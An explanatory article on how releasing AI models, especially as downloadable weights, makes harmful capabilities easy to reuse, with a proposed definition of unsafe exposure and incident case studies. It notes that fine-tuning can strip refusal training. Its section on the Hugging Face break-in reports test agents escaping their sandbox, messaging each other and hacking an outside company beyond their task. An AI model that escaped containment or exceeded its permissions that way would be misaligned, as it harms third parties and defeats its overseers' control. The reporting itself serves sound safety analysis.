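# Unsafe exposure of AI systems: when releasing a model makes its harmful capabilities easy to reuse

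## What is handed over when an AI model is released

Unsafe exposure means giving people access to an AI system on terms that make its harmful capabilities easy to reuse. The system may work exactly as its developer intended, but the risk depends on who can access it and how much of it they get. Some developers keep a model for their own staff, many sell answers from it over the internet, and others post the model on a public site for anyone to download. People use the word "release" for both of the last two, although buyers of answers receive only the model's output, while people who download it receive the model itself.

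### Weights

Most of a modern AI model is a long list of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes layers of small processing units that pass signals to one another, and each weight is the strength of one connection between units. During training, software compares the model's output with an example, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. When training stops, the weights stay fixed and determine what the model produces from any given input. Running the model also requires the architecture (the plan of how the units connect) and a comparatively small program that passes an input through it. The Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition*, counts all three as the model, but the weights are the part that is very expensive to make.

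OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models, the larger of which has 116.8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Training it took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, equivalent to about 240 years on a single chip. The finished model is a 60.8-gibibyte file, which downloads in about an hour and a half over a home connection of 100 megabits per second and fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs on a machine with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

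Someone who holds the weights can run the model without anyone's permission, on a home computer or on rented ones. They can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to take medical notes, or a university might do so to improve a model's grasp of a minority language. Other changes need no new data. Quantization stores the weights with less precision so that they fit on smaller machines, pruning deletes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. All of this usually takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, according to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which expects the gap to widen. Developers also use fine-tuning to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who holds the weights can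 use it to undo that training.

Larger models are harder to run. Mistral's Large 4, whose weights the French company released in autumn 2026, has a trillion parameters. Stored as compactly as OpenAI's model, it would fill well over 500 gigabytes, so just loading it would take at least seven of those 80-gigabyte chips. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that the misuse risk from the largest downloadable models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. That seems right for now, but the obstacles are money and skill. Users need no one's permission, and they can rent the chips by the hour.

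### Hosted models and the API

A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and the user only exchanges messages with it. People can use it through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. For example, a shop's customer-service chatbot may forward a customer's question to an AI company, which computes an answer, sends it back and charges the shop. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it sends back.

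An API customer can write standing instructions for the model, send it thousands of requests automatically and build products that use its answers. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, on the provider's machines and under its rules. Customers cannot inspect or copy the weights, or keep using the model after the provider closes their account.

An API does not hide a model completely. Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that outsiders worked out the undisclosed sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by running a testing toolkit through the API. A customer can also collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The imitation is sometimes good, but the original weights stay with the provider. Every request also passes through the provider's machines, where the provider can log, slow or refuse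 it.

### Open-weight and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the code that produced the weights and information about the training data. The developer need not publish all the data, but must give enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system (InfoQ, 2024). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied this information about their data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Pythia from the collective EleutherAI as complete releases. He places Nvidia's Nemotron between the open-weight and complete releases, since Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all. Lambert classifies Moonshot's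 Kimi models as open-weight, whereas CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, also calls them open source.

The difference between open-weight and fully open models matters a great deal to scientists, who can't rebuild or fully audit a model without knowing what went into it. It hardly matters to someone intent on misuse, because they can already run and alter an open-weight model without rebuilding it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, reached a similar conclusion in its *Preliminary Report* (2026). Its table comparing kinds of openness rates the developer's ability to mitigate misuse as "almost none" for both open-weight and fully open models, and as "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models.

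Licences offer limited protection. Some developers attach terms of use to the download, as Meta does with its Llama models. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite allegations that Llama models were used in Chinese military work, which those terms expressly forbade. They argue that technical access to the weights therefore deserves more attention than the licence terms.

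Downloadable models are also not far behind hosted ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026 he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

### Who can do what at each level of access

Solaiman sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use seven. Four levels are enough to show who gains control and who loses it.

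| | Internal use | Selected customers | Public app or API | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run** | Developer's staff | Staff and approved customers | Anyone the provider accepts as a user | Anyone with the hardware |
| **Inspect the weights** | Developer | Developer | Developer | Anyone |
| **Change** | Developer | Developer; customers only as far as it allows | Developer; users only as far as it allows | Anyone |
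| **Copy** | Developer | Developer | Developer | Anyone |
| **Monitor use** | Developer | Provider | Provider | Whoever runs the copy |
| **Withdraw** | Developer | Provider | Provider | Nobody, once copies exist |

A level describes one way of offering access to a model, so a single model can sit at several levels at once. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic reserves it mainly for organisations that pass its verification programmes. Mistral offers Large 4 both through an API and as a download.

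Moving from selected customers to a public API lets in many more people, but the provider still controls access. Once people can download the model, the provider loses control over the items in all six rows. A developer can try to restrict downloads by approving applicants one at a time. Solaiman calls this unreliable as a technical mechanism because an approved person can send the file to someone else, though she grants that it still adds a barrier.

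A company that hosts a model can decide later to publish its weights, but once it has published them, as in the bottom row, it cannot reverse the decision. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists halting downloads among the measures that can slow a model's spread. But this does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central copy to take down. NTIA adds that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes takedown requests more likely to work against them than against small ones.

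The provider of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Many downloaders want a copy that no one else can change or withdraw. According to the UN panel, open-weight models benefit countries that depend on foreign technology because sensitive data can stay in the country and no producer can revoke access.

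### Safeguards inside the model and around it

ChatGPT is a system that combines one or more models with a chat interface, web access and other software, some of which is there to prevent harm. A safeguard can therefore be in the model itself or in the software around it, and what happens to the safeguard when the model's weights are released depends on which of these it is in.

Some safeguards are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model receives them too. One is trained refusal. OpenAI fine-tuned the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of requests, and a newly downloaded copy does so, though its new owner can remove this behavior. Another is a gap in the model's knowledge. Before training, OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, so that the model would have less of it to reveal.

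Other safeguards operate outside the model. Filters are separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. Account checks establish who is using it, limits on the number of requests restrict bulk use, and monitoring looks for patterns of abuse across many conversations. All of these depend on someone controlling the user's access to the model. A developer can include a filter in the download, but not account checks or monitoring, and the downloader decides whether to turn the filter on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves output filters out of its research agenda partly because anyone running an open-weight model can trivially disable them. The UK AI Security Institute agrees that filters are easy to disable but still considers them useful, because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated abusers and give honest developers something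 ready-made to build into a product.

Mistral's release of Large 4 illustrates both kinds of protection. According to a Russian trade-press article, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), the company reports that the model refuses an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three public tests, which it says is the highest rate among open models. It also warns that the protections on its API do not automatically carry over to copies hosted by others, and that teams running the model themselves must build their own. OpenAI attached a similar notice to gpt-oss. A careful company will follow such advice, but someone who downloaded the model to escape the filters has no reason to.

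### An image generator, first as a website and then as a download

In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, and the model soon spread widely.

Suppose a user of such a website asks for a fake nude picture of a colleague. One filter can reject the request, and another can check the finished picture before the user sees it. The provider can also close the accounts of people who keep trying, and put a hidden mark in every image to make it easier to recognise as synthetic if it appears elsewhere. If users find a wording that gets past the filter, the provider can block it for everyone the same day.

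Suppose the same user instead downloads the weights and runs the generator at home. The provider never receives the request, so it can't filter it or suspend an account over it. The user can switch off any filter that came with the download, leave out the hidden mark, and fine-tune the model on photographs of the colleague until the likeness is good. The provider will probably learn of the picture only if it spreads, and even then will have no record linking it to anyone. The provider may still enforce all its rules on its website, but only for people who use the model there.

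## When exposure counts as unsafe

Easy access alone can't make a release unsafe, because most people who download an image generator never harm anyone with it. The term "unsafe exposure" comes from *GMF*, the AI Incident Database's scheme for classifying the causes of AI failures. The database is a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, and its annotators can choose "Unsafe Exposure or Access" as a cause. This category has a label and a count but no published definition.

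### Where the label comes from

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, proposed a way to work out why an AI system failed when the only evidence is press coverage. ("Open source" in the title means publicly reported, not open models.) Their scheme, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), has three lists of labels. The goals list covers what a system is for, such as translation or face recognition. The methods list covers how its makers built it, for example with a particular kind of neural network. The failures list covers technical causes of harm, including unsafe exposure.

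In Pittaras and McGregor's example, Israeli police detained a Palestinian who had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, because Facebook's software had translated it as "attack them". The annotator first identifies the software's goal as translation, which is obvious from the coverage, then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", to see which methods and failures other people found. One article on the arrest mentioned that Facebook had moved to neural networks, so the annotator can record that as the method. Nobody outside Facebook could examine the software, so the annotator has to infer the cause from the method, the similar cases and what experts know about translation systems. Pittaras and McGregor infer that the training data was skewed and insufficient, a familiar problem for Arabic with its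 many dialects.

Because so much of this is inference, annotators tag every label as either "known", meaning they are almost certain that the cause contributed, or "potential", meaning it probably did. In the first batch of 41 incidents, slightly more than half of all labels were potential. Annotators also attach the passages that support each label and can add a comment explaining their choice. In a later version of the paper, Pittaras and McGregor estimate that annotating an incident takes three to five minutes when suitable labels already exist, and 20 to 30 minutes when the annotator has to create new ones.

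Each GMF label was meant to have a description of up to 30 words, so that annotators would know exactly what it meant. The AI Incident Database's GMF page, in a copy from July 2026, gives none for "Unsafe Exposure or Access", and none seems to exist elsewhere. The label alone could cover a chatbot that trolls can talk to, a face-recognition app on sale to stalkers, or a server that leaks private files. The database includes one such leak, in which a repository for sharing AI models exposed confidential Microsoft data rather than a harmful capability.

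### Forty-seven incidents

On the July 2026 page, unsafe exposure is the second most frequent known failure, with 47 incidents. Generalization failure, in which a system copes badly with situations unlike its training data, is first with 68. Lack of transparency is third with 42, followed by distributional bias with 39 and the hazard of generating misinformation with 36. Exposure is not among the five most frequent potential failures, the fifth of which has 15 incidents, so annotators who used the label were usually sure of it. Perhaps this is because reporters tend to mention who could use a system but can rarely find out what data it learned from.

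The ranking is weak evidence of how common the failure is, because annotators have labelled only part of the database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by the database's editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, reports 188 incidents with GMF labels out of more than 750. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that the database held 1,366 incidents by March 2026 and that most reports still lacked labels from any such scheme. Many incidents also have several causes. The first 41 averaged 3.78 each, and the five most frequent known failures add up to 232, more than the 188 labelled incidents. If the number of labelled incidents has barely changed since that count, about one in four of them involved unsafe exposure, but that share may not hold for the thousand or more incidents without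 labels.

The unlabelled incidents probably look different. Among the labelled ones, 37 concern self-driving cars, 24 face recognition and only 18 chatbots, a mix that seems several years out of date. Across the whole database, a language model that classifies incidents for MIT tagged about half as intentionally caused. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which examined 499 incidents, traces most of them to the way people used the systems. Unsafe exposure is likely to be most common in such incidents. But Paeth and colleagues see a tension between GMF, which classifies technical failures, and malicious uses such as deepfakes, in which the AI may work well. They suggest that annotators need not apply GMF to those cases, but following that advice strictly would leave the label off the incidents that fit it best.

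Even a fully labelled database would contain only the incidents that people chose to submit, so MIT warns of sampling bias. The GMF page also does not name the 47 incidents. An obvious candidate is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, which concerns the leak of Stable Diffusion. Users of the anonymous message board 4chan reportedly used the model to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. It is unclear whether annotators gave this incident the label.

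### A working definition

Some researchers describe exposure without using the word "unsafe". *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, includes a field for who had which kind of access to the model and its data. In its example, a client could query a model through an API, while outsiders had no access. Annotators can fill in such a field with little disagreement, but a developer can't tell from it whether the access is too broad.

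The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) asks that new taxonomies have definitions clear enough to settle disputes. The definition below is this reference's own and aims for that standard. Exposure is unsafe when four conditions hold together:

- Capability: the system can do serious harm, or someone can cheaply make it able to.
- Reach: people who would do that harm can get access to the system.
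- Cost: defeating the safeguards costs those people less than the result is worth to them.
- Difference: the release makes the harm likelier than it would have been.

"Serious" includes a fake nude of a real person as well as a death or a large theft. By this definition, Stable Diffusion was unsafe to publish in 2022. It could produce sexual deepfakes, people who wanted them could download it, its filter was easy to switch off, and few models of similar quality were free to download.

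Without the condition on capability, nearly every release would count as unsafe. For example, a program that writes insulting limericks is available to people who want to insult others, has no safeguards to defeat, and makes them more likely to produce insulting limericks.

Reach matters because access can lead to harm that nobody intended. Anthropic offers its less restricted model, Claude Mythos, mainly to organisations it has verified. Suppose a bank's security team uses Mythos to test its own network and accidentally takes down the payment system. The harm is serious, no safeguard prevented it, and it would not have happened if Anthropic had not released the model. But nobody at the bank intended it. The fault lies in the system or in how the staff used it, and stricter checks on customers' intentions would not have helped. If a criminal gang passes the verification or buys an employee's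 login, people who want to do harm can reach Mythos, and the exposure may then count as unsafe.

Whether the condition on cost is met depends on the harm and who might do it, so a verdict has to specify both. Suppose a voice-cloning website makes customers read out a random sentence in the voice they want to copy. If a con artist needs two days and $500 to get round this check, and phoning somebody's grandmother in a cloned voice brings in $300 on average, the fraud would lose money on average. A few con artists will misjudge this and try anyway, so the website makes fraud slightly more likely. It would be odd to call it unsafe for that reason, since hardly any service open to the public could pass such a test. But the same check is close to useless against someone who plans to imitate a company's finance director and ask for $2 million, and the website is unsafe in that case unless it has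 stronger protection.

The condition on difference has to compare a release with what abusers could actually have used instead. Without this condition, a student's image generator would count as an unsafe release even if it were slightly worse than those people have been downloading for years and added almost nothing to the supply of deepfakes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

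Releasing an open-weight model could make attacks more likely even if hackers have had access to an equally capable closed model for six months, because they can run the open-weight model without a provider's filters and monitoring. Releasing another open-weight model of the same strength a month later would probably add much less risk.

The conditions overlap. Releasing a system will rarely make deliberate harm much more likely if nobody who wants to do harm can reach it, or if its safeguards are too hard to beat. Someone who could measure the increase in risk directly would hardly need to ask about access and safeguards, but nobody can measure it before a release. A developer can find out who will have access and can pay testers to attack the safeguards, but has to guess what would happen without the release. Paeth and colleagues meet the same difficulty with incidents that have already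 happened. Calling an AI system the cause of a harm implies that the harm would not have happened without it, and sometimes no one can establish that.

### Missing skills and tools with two uses

The capability condition also covers systems that someone could cheaply make dangerous, because testing a model only as released can mislead. Suppose a developer keeps virology out of the training data, and the model fails every question about dangerous viruses. If a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning on published papers makes it competent, the model already had most of what it needed, and publishing its weights effectively makes the skill public.

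If fine-tuning a released model to do something harmful takes a team of specialists and several million dollars, the harmful skill comes mostly from the team. They could probably have done about as well with another model, so the release makes little difference. Many cases will fall between this and cheap fine-tuning, and what counts as cheap depends on who is paying, since a sum that stops a lone fraudster will not stop a government. A developer can roughly estimate how hard the fine-tuning would be by trying it on a copy of the model before release. If a model lacks knowledge about viruses, that gap is more reassuring when the model is hosted, because the provider decides whether customers may fine-tune it and can refuse training data about viruses.

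Tools that find software flaws are harder to judge because they are useful to both attackers and defenders. The Linux news site LWN reports that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and his team are reviewing more than 500 potentially exploitable crashes in the Linux kernel. If developers fix such flaws before attackers exploit them, everyone is safer. But language models still report problems that don't exist, so a person has to check each crash. The kernel's security team then has to rank it, write a candidate fix and see that fix through the rest of the process, while an attacker may need only one exploitable crash.

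Defensive use counts under the definition to the extent that it prevents the harm. If publishing a model that finds software flaws leads to so many repairs that attacks become rarer overall, the release isn't unsafe, even if many criminals use the model. Whether attacks become rarer or more common depends a good deal on timing. Carlini believes that open-weight models are catching up quickly and that open-source projects need a plan within months. Giving maintainers a model six months before everyone else could keep its release from being unsafe.

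Benefits that do not help prevent the harm do not make an exposure safe. A model might teach chemistry to thousands of students and also help someone make nerve gas. The lessons do not prevent the poisoning, so the exposure is unsafe if it meets the four conditions. Publishing the model might still be the right choice, but a developer who thinks the release is worth the danger should say so rather than call it safe.

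### Judging the decision by what the developer could know

"Unsafe" describes the decision to give access to a model, judged by what the developer knew or could have found out at the time. Harm that follows is evidence about that decision but doesn't settle whether it was unsafe, because harm can follow even a careful release. A release can also be unsafe without causing harm, just as a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still driven unsafely.

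Annotators of the AI Incident Database work backward from a harm to its causes. Their 47 incidents may therefore include sensible releases that turned out badly, and they leave out reckless releases that nobody has exploited yet. The database can cover some of these, because its editors also record near misses as incidents, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, and use the term "issue" for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". They plan to align "issue" with the OECD's term "hazard".

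A release can be unsafe even if it has harmed nobody so far. A clean record is more reassuring when people would expect to see the harm often. Sexual deepfakes are common and their victims often complain, so three years without complaints about an image generator would be fairly good evidence that it was harmless in this respect. But suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an attack with an engineered virus from 0.1% to 1%. The chance of three years without an attack would fall only from 99.7% to 97%, so three such years would be almost no evidence that the model hadn't raised the risk. Some harm also goes unnoticed, or nobody connects it with the model. For example, people who find malicious code may be unable to tell which model wrote it.

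This standard is hardest to apply to capabilities discovered after release. Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. In early 2025, researchers released about a thousand worked solutions, and fine-tuning on examples like these could cheaply teach an older model to reason at length before answering. Meta could not have tested for this improvement before release because the examples did not exist yet, so it would have been unfair to blame Meta for not doing so if someone had later used the improved model for a serious crime.

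Developers today have less of an excuse, because they know to expect other people to get more out of a model than its makers did, even if they can't predict the next technique. They also can't take the weights back once they publish them, so they need to leave a safety margin. If a model falls just short of helping someone make a nerve agent in this month's tests, its developer has good reason not to publish the weights.

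The standard covers what developers could have found out as well as what they knew, because judging them only by what they knew would reward them for not looking. If a week of fine-tuning would have revealed a dangerous skill, a developer who skipped that week should be judged the same as one who saw the result and published anyway. There is no exact answer to how much testing is enough, but the amount should increase with the possible harm and with how hard the decision is to reverse. A developer should therefore test more before publishing weights than before opening an API.

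Another objection is that calling an exposure "unsafe" in this sense criticises whoever made the decision, whereas the database's policy is that categories should describe incidents without blaming anyone. This objection is fair for databases, where a neutral record of who had access would probably work better. It is weaker for a developer deciding whether to release a model, who needs to know which decisions would deserve criticism.

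The provider of a hosted model can still decide how people use it after release. Suppose a provider learns in March that users can talk its chatbot into writing working ransomware. If it has changed nothing by April, it is knowingly giving people access to a dangerous capability, and access that was reasonable in February has become unsafe. The developer of an open-weight model who learns the same thing in March can't restrict the copies people already have.

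## How unsafe exposure differs from malfunction, misuse and breach

News reports about an AI harm tend to blame a faulty system, a malicious user or a hacker. They less often mention whoever decided that the malicious user could have the system in the first place. Four questions help to keep these causes apart:

- Malfunction: did the system fail to do what its makers built it to do?
- Misuse: did a person intend the harm?
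- Breach: did someone get access that the owner had refused?
- Unsafe exposure: did the owner grant access on terms that made the harm easy?

The "owner" here is whoever controls access, usually the developer or provider. Asking about unsafe exposure is shorthand for asking whether the conditions of capability, reach, cost and difference hold.

Suppose a company runs a website that clones voices. If a customer uploads her own voice and gets a stranger's back, the software has malfunctioned. If a con artist clones a young man's voice to ask his grandmother for money, that is misuse, even though the software worked as intended. If a hacker steals an employee's password and copies the model's weights, that is a breach. If the company lets anyone clone anyone else's voice from a ten-second clip without checking who is speaking, it has probably exposed the system unsafely.

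The answer to more than one of these questions can be yes for the same event, because they are about different parties. When the con artist uses the website with no checks, "misuse" describes what he did and "unsafe exposure" describes what the company did. Both descriptions can be true, though people sometimes argue over which one is right.

All four answers can also be no. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes a scheduling program that Starbucks used to match staff to the expected number of customers. The program worked, but workers' shifts kept changing at short notice and their weekly hours varied widely. Nobody broke in, and Starbucks probably didn't mean to hurt its staff. Hoffmann calls this "integration harm", which is damage that a working system causes because it doesn't suit the place where it is used.

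The line between misuse and breach is less clear when a user tricks a hosted model into answering a request it should refuse. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) counts this as a security incident. That makes sense for a provider's security team, which has to fix the weakness. But this user has an account from the provider, unlike someone who logs in with a stolen password. If one sentence of pretence gets past the refusal, the provider's terms of access are part of the problem too.

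Hoffmann also reserves "misuse" for harm that the developer did not want. She classes an app designed to undress women in photographs as "harm by design", because the developer and the user want the same thing. Such an app can still meet the definition of unsafe exposure, but the term would understate what the developer did.

### Stable Diffusion in 2022

Incident 314 in the AI Incident Database, in which 4chan users reportedly made celebrity deepfakes with the leaked Stable Diffusion, fits more than one of these descriptions. The record is based on a single news article.

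The model did not malfunction, since it drew what people asked for. It was misuse, because the users intended the harm, or at least made the pictures knowing that the celebrities had not agreed. It was also a breach, because the weights leaked before Stability AI had opened them to the public. But the company published the same weights later that month, as planned, so the same people could have made the same pictures a little later without the leak. They could keep making them because Stability AI itself decided to release the weights.

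MIT's machine-generated classification of the incident has three fields for the cause, which give the entity as human, the intent as intentional and the timing as post-deployment. These values correctly describe the 4chan users but leave out Stability AI. A release doesn't fit clearly into either timing category, because it is the event that separates "pre-deployment" from "post-deployment". Someone who read only these fields would learn that people had deliberately done harm with a system already in use, but would have no reason to ask how those people got the system.

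The record also lists Stability AI as both the deployer and a harmed party, which is reasonable if the harm was the leak but less so if it was the deepfakes. The incident's MIT classification is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which fits pornography poorly. The page lists no other classification, so annotators have probably not given the incident GMF's label for unsafe exposure.

### The LLaMA leak and the GenNomis database

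Meta's LLaMA leak was a clearer case of breach. In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, but not to the general public. About a week later, someone posted the files on 4chan as a BitTorrent download, which made them available to anyone.

Meta had sent complete copies of LLaMA to people outside the company, any of whom could pass them on. That June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that it should have known the model would spread widely. Their criticism of Meta's terms of access is fair, but a model can spread without making serious harm much more likely. Anyone could already use models of roughly similar ability through an API, so a spammer had little need for LLaMA. The leak was probably not an unsafe exposure, because it is doubtful that it met the conditions on capability and difference.

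In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. In both cases the public got complete copies of a model, but Meta chose to release Llama 2, so it could not blame a leaker for what people did with it.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1010* concerns GenNomis, a South Korean service that swapped faces in pictures and made fake nudes. In March 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found a database linked to GenNomis that anyone could open without a password. It held nearly 100,000 files, many of them explicit deepfakes, including some of celebrities and children.

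People usually call this a data breach, although Fowler did not have to defeat any protection. It counts as a breach if leaving out the password was a mistake, because then the company had not meant to let strangers in. The database exposed a collection of pictures but not the software that made them. A stranger who found it could view and spread the pictures, which could greatly harm the people in them, but could not use it to digitally undress a new victim. GenNomis's customers could do that because the company sold it as a service, and that service was the unsafe exposure. MIT's classification covers only the leak, as an unintentional compromise of privacy, so it leaves out the service, which the company offered deliberately.

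### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an AI had run the attack but not whose AI it was. According to the disclosure, the AI could have been either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed with prompts or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Either would have pointed to misuse, and perhaps to unsafe exposure.

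Both guesses were wrong. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and switched off the filters it uses in its products, so that it could measure their maximum capabilities. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how a test of AI agents turned into a real attack. The agents had to break into pieces of software and retrieve a hidden answer from each. They worked on isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server that was online. They used flaws in this server to reach the internet and to leave one another messages. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and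 these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Some agents looked for solutions elsewhere and got into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on dozens of servers and copied a limited amount of private data. Most of these agents already had the hidden answer, but in many cases they continued because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it.

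The agents malfunctioned, in the sense that OpenAI had built them to solve the test and they attacked an unrelated company instead. One of them wrote in its reasoning that this was arguably unauthorised. The attack was also a breach, because Hugging Face had not given them access. But it was not misuse, because no person directed or wanted it.

It was not unsafe exposure either, although OpenAI's control of access plainly failed. In an unsafe exposure, people who want to do harm can reach the model. The public had no access to this prototype, even though it could connect to the public internet. The damage resulted from failures in both the agents' conduct and their containment. The agents would have done no damage if they had stuck to their task, and far less if the network had contained them. OpenAI says it is working on both problems, with stricter requirements for how its models behave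 and more isolated test computers.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late May one of its teams noticed that an agent was leaving messages and reaching the internet. When the package server broke down in early July, the people who rebuilt it did not grasp how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, have also analysed the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Most public information about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI.

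A similar attack could easily involve unsafe exposure in future. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable ability soon. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of such a model and a criminal gang uses it to break into Hugging Face. The model would have worked as designed, the gang would have misused it, and the developer's release of the weights would be the unsafe exposure.

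### How studies of incidents count causes

Unsafe exposure rarely appears in incident statistics, partly because of how researchers count. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* has the most detailed figures. Two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University sorted its 499 incidents, which came from the AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC collection. They practised together on a tenth, sorted the rest separately, and resolved every disagreement through discussion. Each incident could have several causes.

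The researchers found problems with how people used the system in 301 incidents, or about 60%. These included 198 cases of malicious use, as well as cases such as lawyers failing to check a chatbot's answers. Problems in development, such as made-up facts, occurred in 118 incidents, and problems in design, such as careless data collection, in 112. Only nine incidents, less than 2%, had a cause connected with release.

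This doesn't show that bad releases are rare. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* has only two categories for release, which cover developers who failed to explain what their system could do and developers who failed to anticipate a plausible use. A developer who knew exactly how people would abuse a model and published it anyway fits neither. The researchers also looked for the causes closest to the harm, and in deliberate abuse that is nearly always what the user did. But whenever they could identify the tool used to make fake nudes, it was built on a freely downloadable model such as Stable Diffusion.

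An early version of *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* described the incidents as "caused by" problems of use. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version uses "associated with" instead, which is the strongest claim press reports can support.

MIT's incident tracker labels about half of all incidents as intentional and only 2% as occurring before deployment. MIT says the language model that assigns these labels agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article with the evidence has not been published yet, and MIT recommends treating the patterns as indicative.

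Intentional harm used to make up a much smaller share of recorded incidents. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) found some malicious intent in eight of the 92 incidents then in the database. They counted two in which the only "malicious" party was software, such as a video-game opponent that exploited a bug to overpower human players. The increase from under 9% to about half is probably mostly real, because anyone with a browser can now use tools that imitate faces and voices. MIT finds that the systems most often involved in incidents are now those for making deepfake videos. But two people reading 92 reports and a language model reading more than a thousand will not judge intent in exactly the same way, and journalists may also have become more interested in stories about deepfakes.

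Malfunctions are still very common when a study covers all kinds of AI. Hoffmann randomly sampled 200 incidents from the database and linked 89 to errors, bias or other system failures. In another 48, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved.

Hoffmann also warns that intent is a matter of degree. Some developers neglect to consider the consequences, and others recklessly disregard harm that is easy to foresee. She places both groups between true accidents and deliberate harm. Most unsafe exposures probably belong in this middle range. Judging such cases would require knowing how the company reached its decision, which the public seldom does, so she treats unclear cases as unintentional.

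### Does the user's choice clear the developer?

When someone misuses a model, its developer can reply that the user did the harm and the developer didn't. Spelled out, this defence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Releasing a model does not harm anyone by itself. Harm follows only if a user decides to cause it.
2. The user decides freely. Nobody forces or tricks them into it.
3. If someone freely decides to cause a harm, that person is to blame for it, and people who merely made it possible are not.
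4. Therefore the developer is not to blame.

The first premise is true of deliberate harm, and the second is usually true. Nobody made the 4chan users produce pornography. The conclusion depends on the third premise, which is false as a general rule. If a hotel gives a room key to anyone who asks and a thief robs a guest, the thief is fully to blame, but the hotel is also to blame.

Still, the premise has some merit, since hardly anyone blames a supermarket when a customer stabs somebody with a kitchen knife. The hotel and the supermarket both made a crime possible, but the hotel is more to blame because it could easily have foreseen the theft and prevented it at almost no cost.

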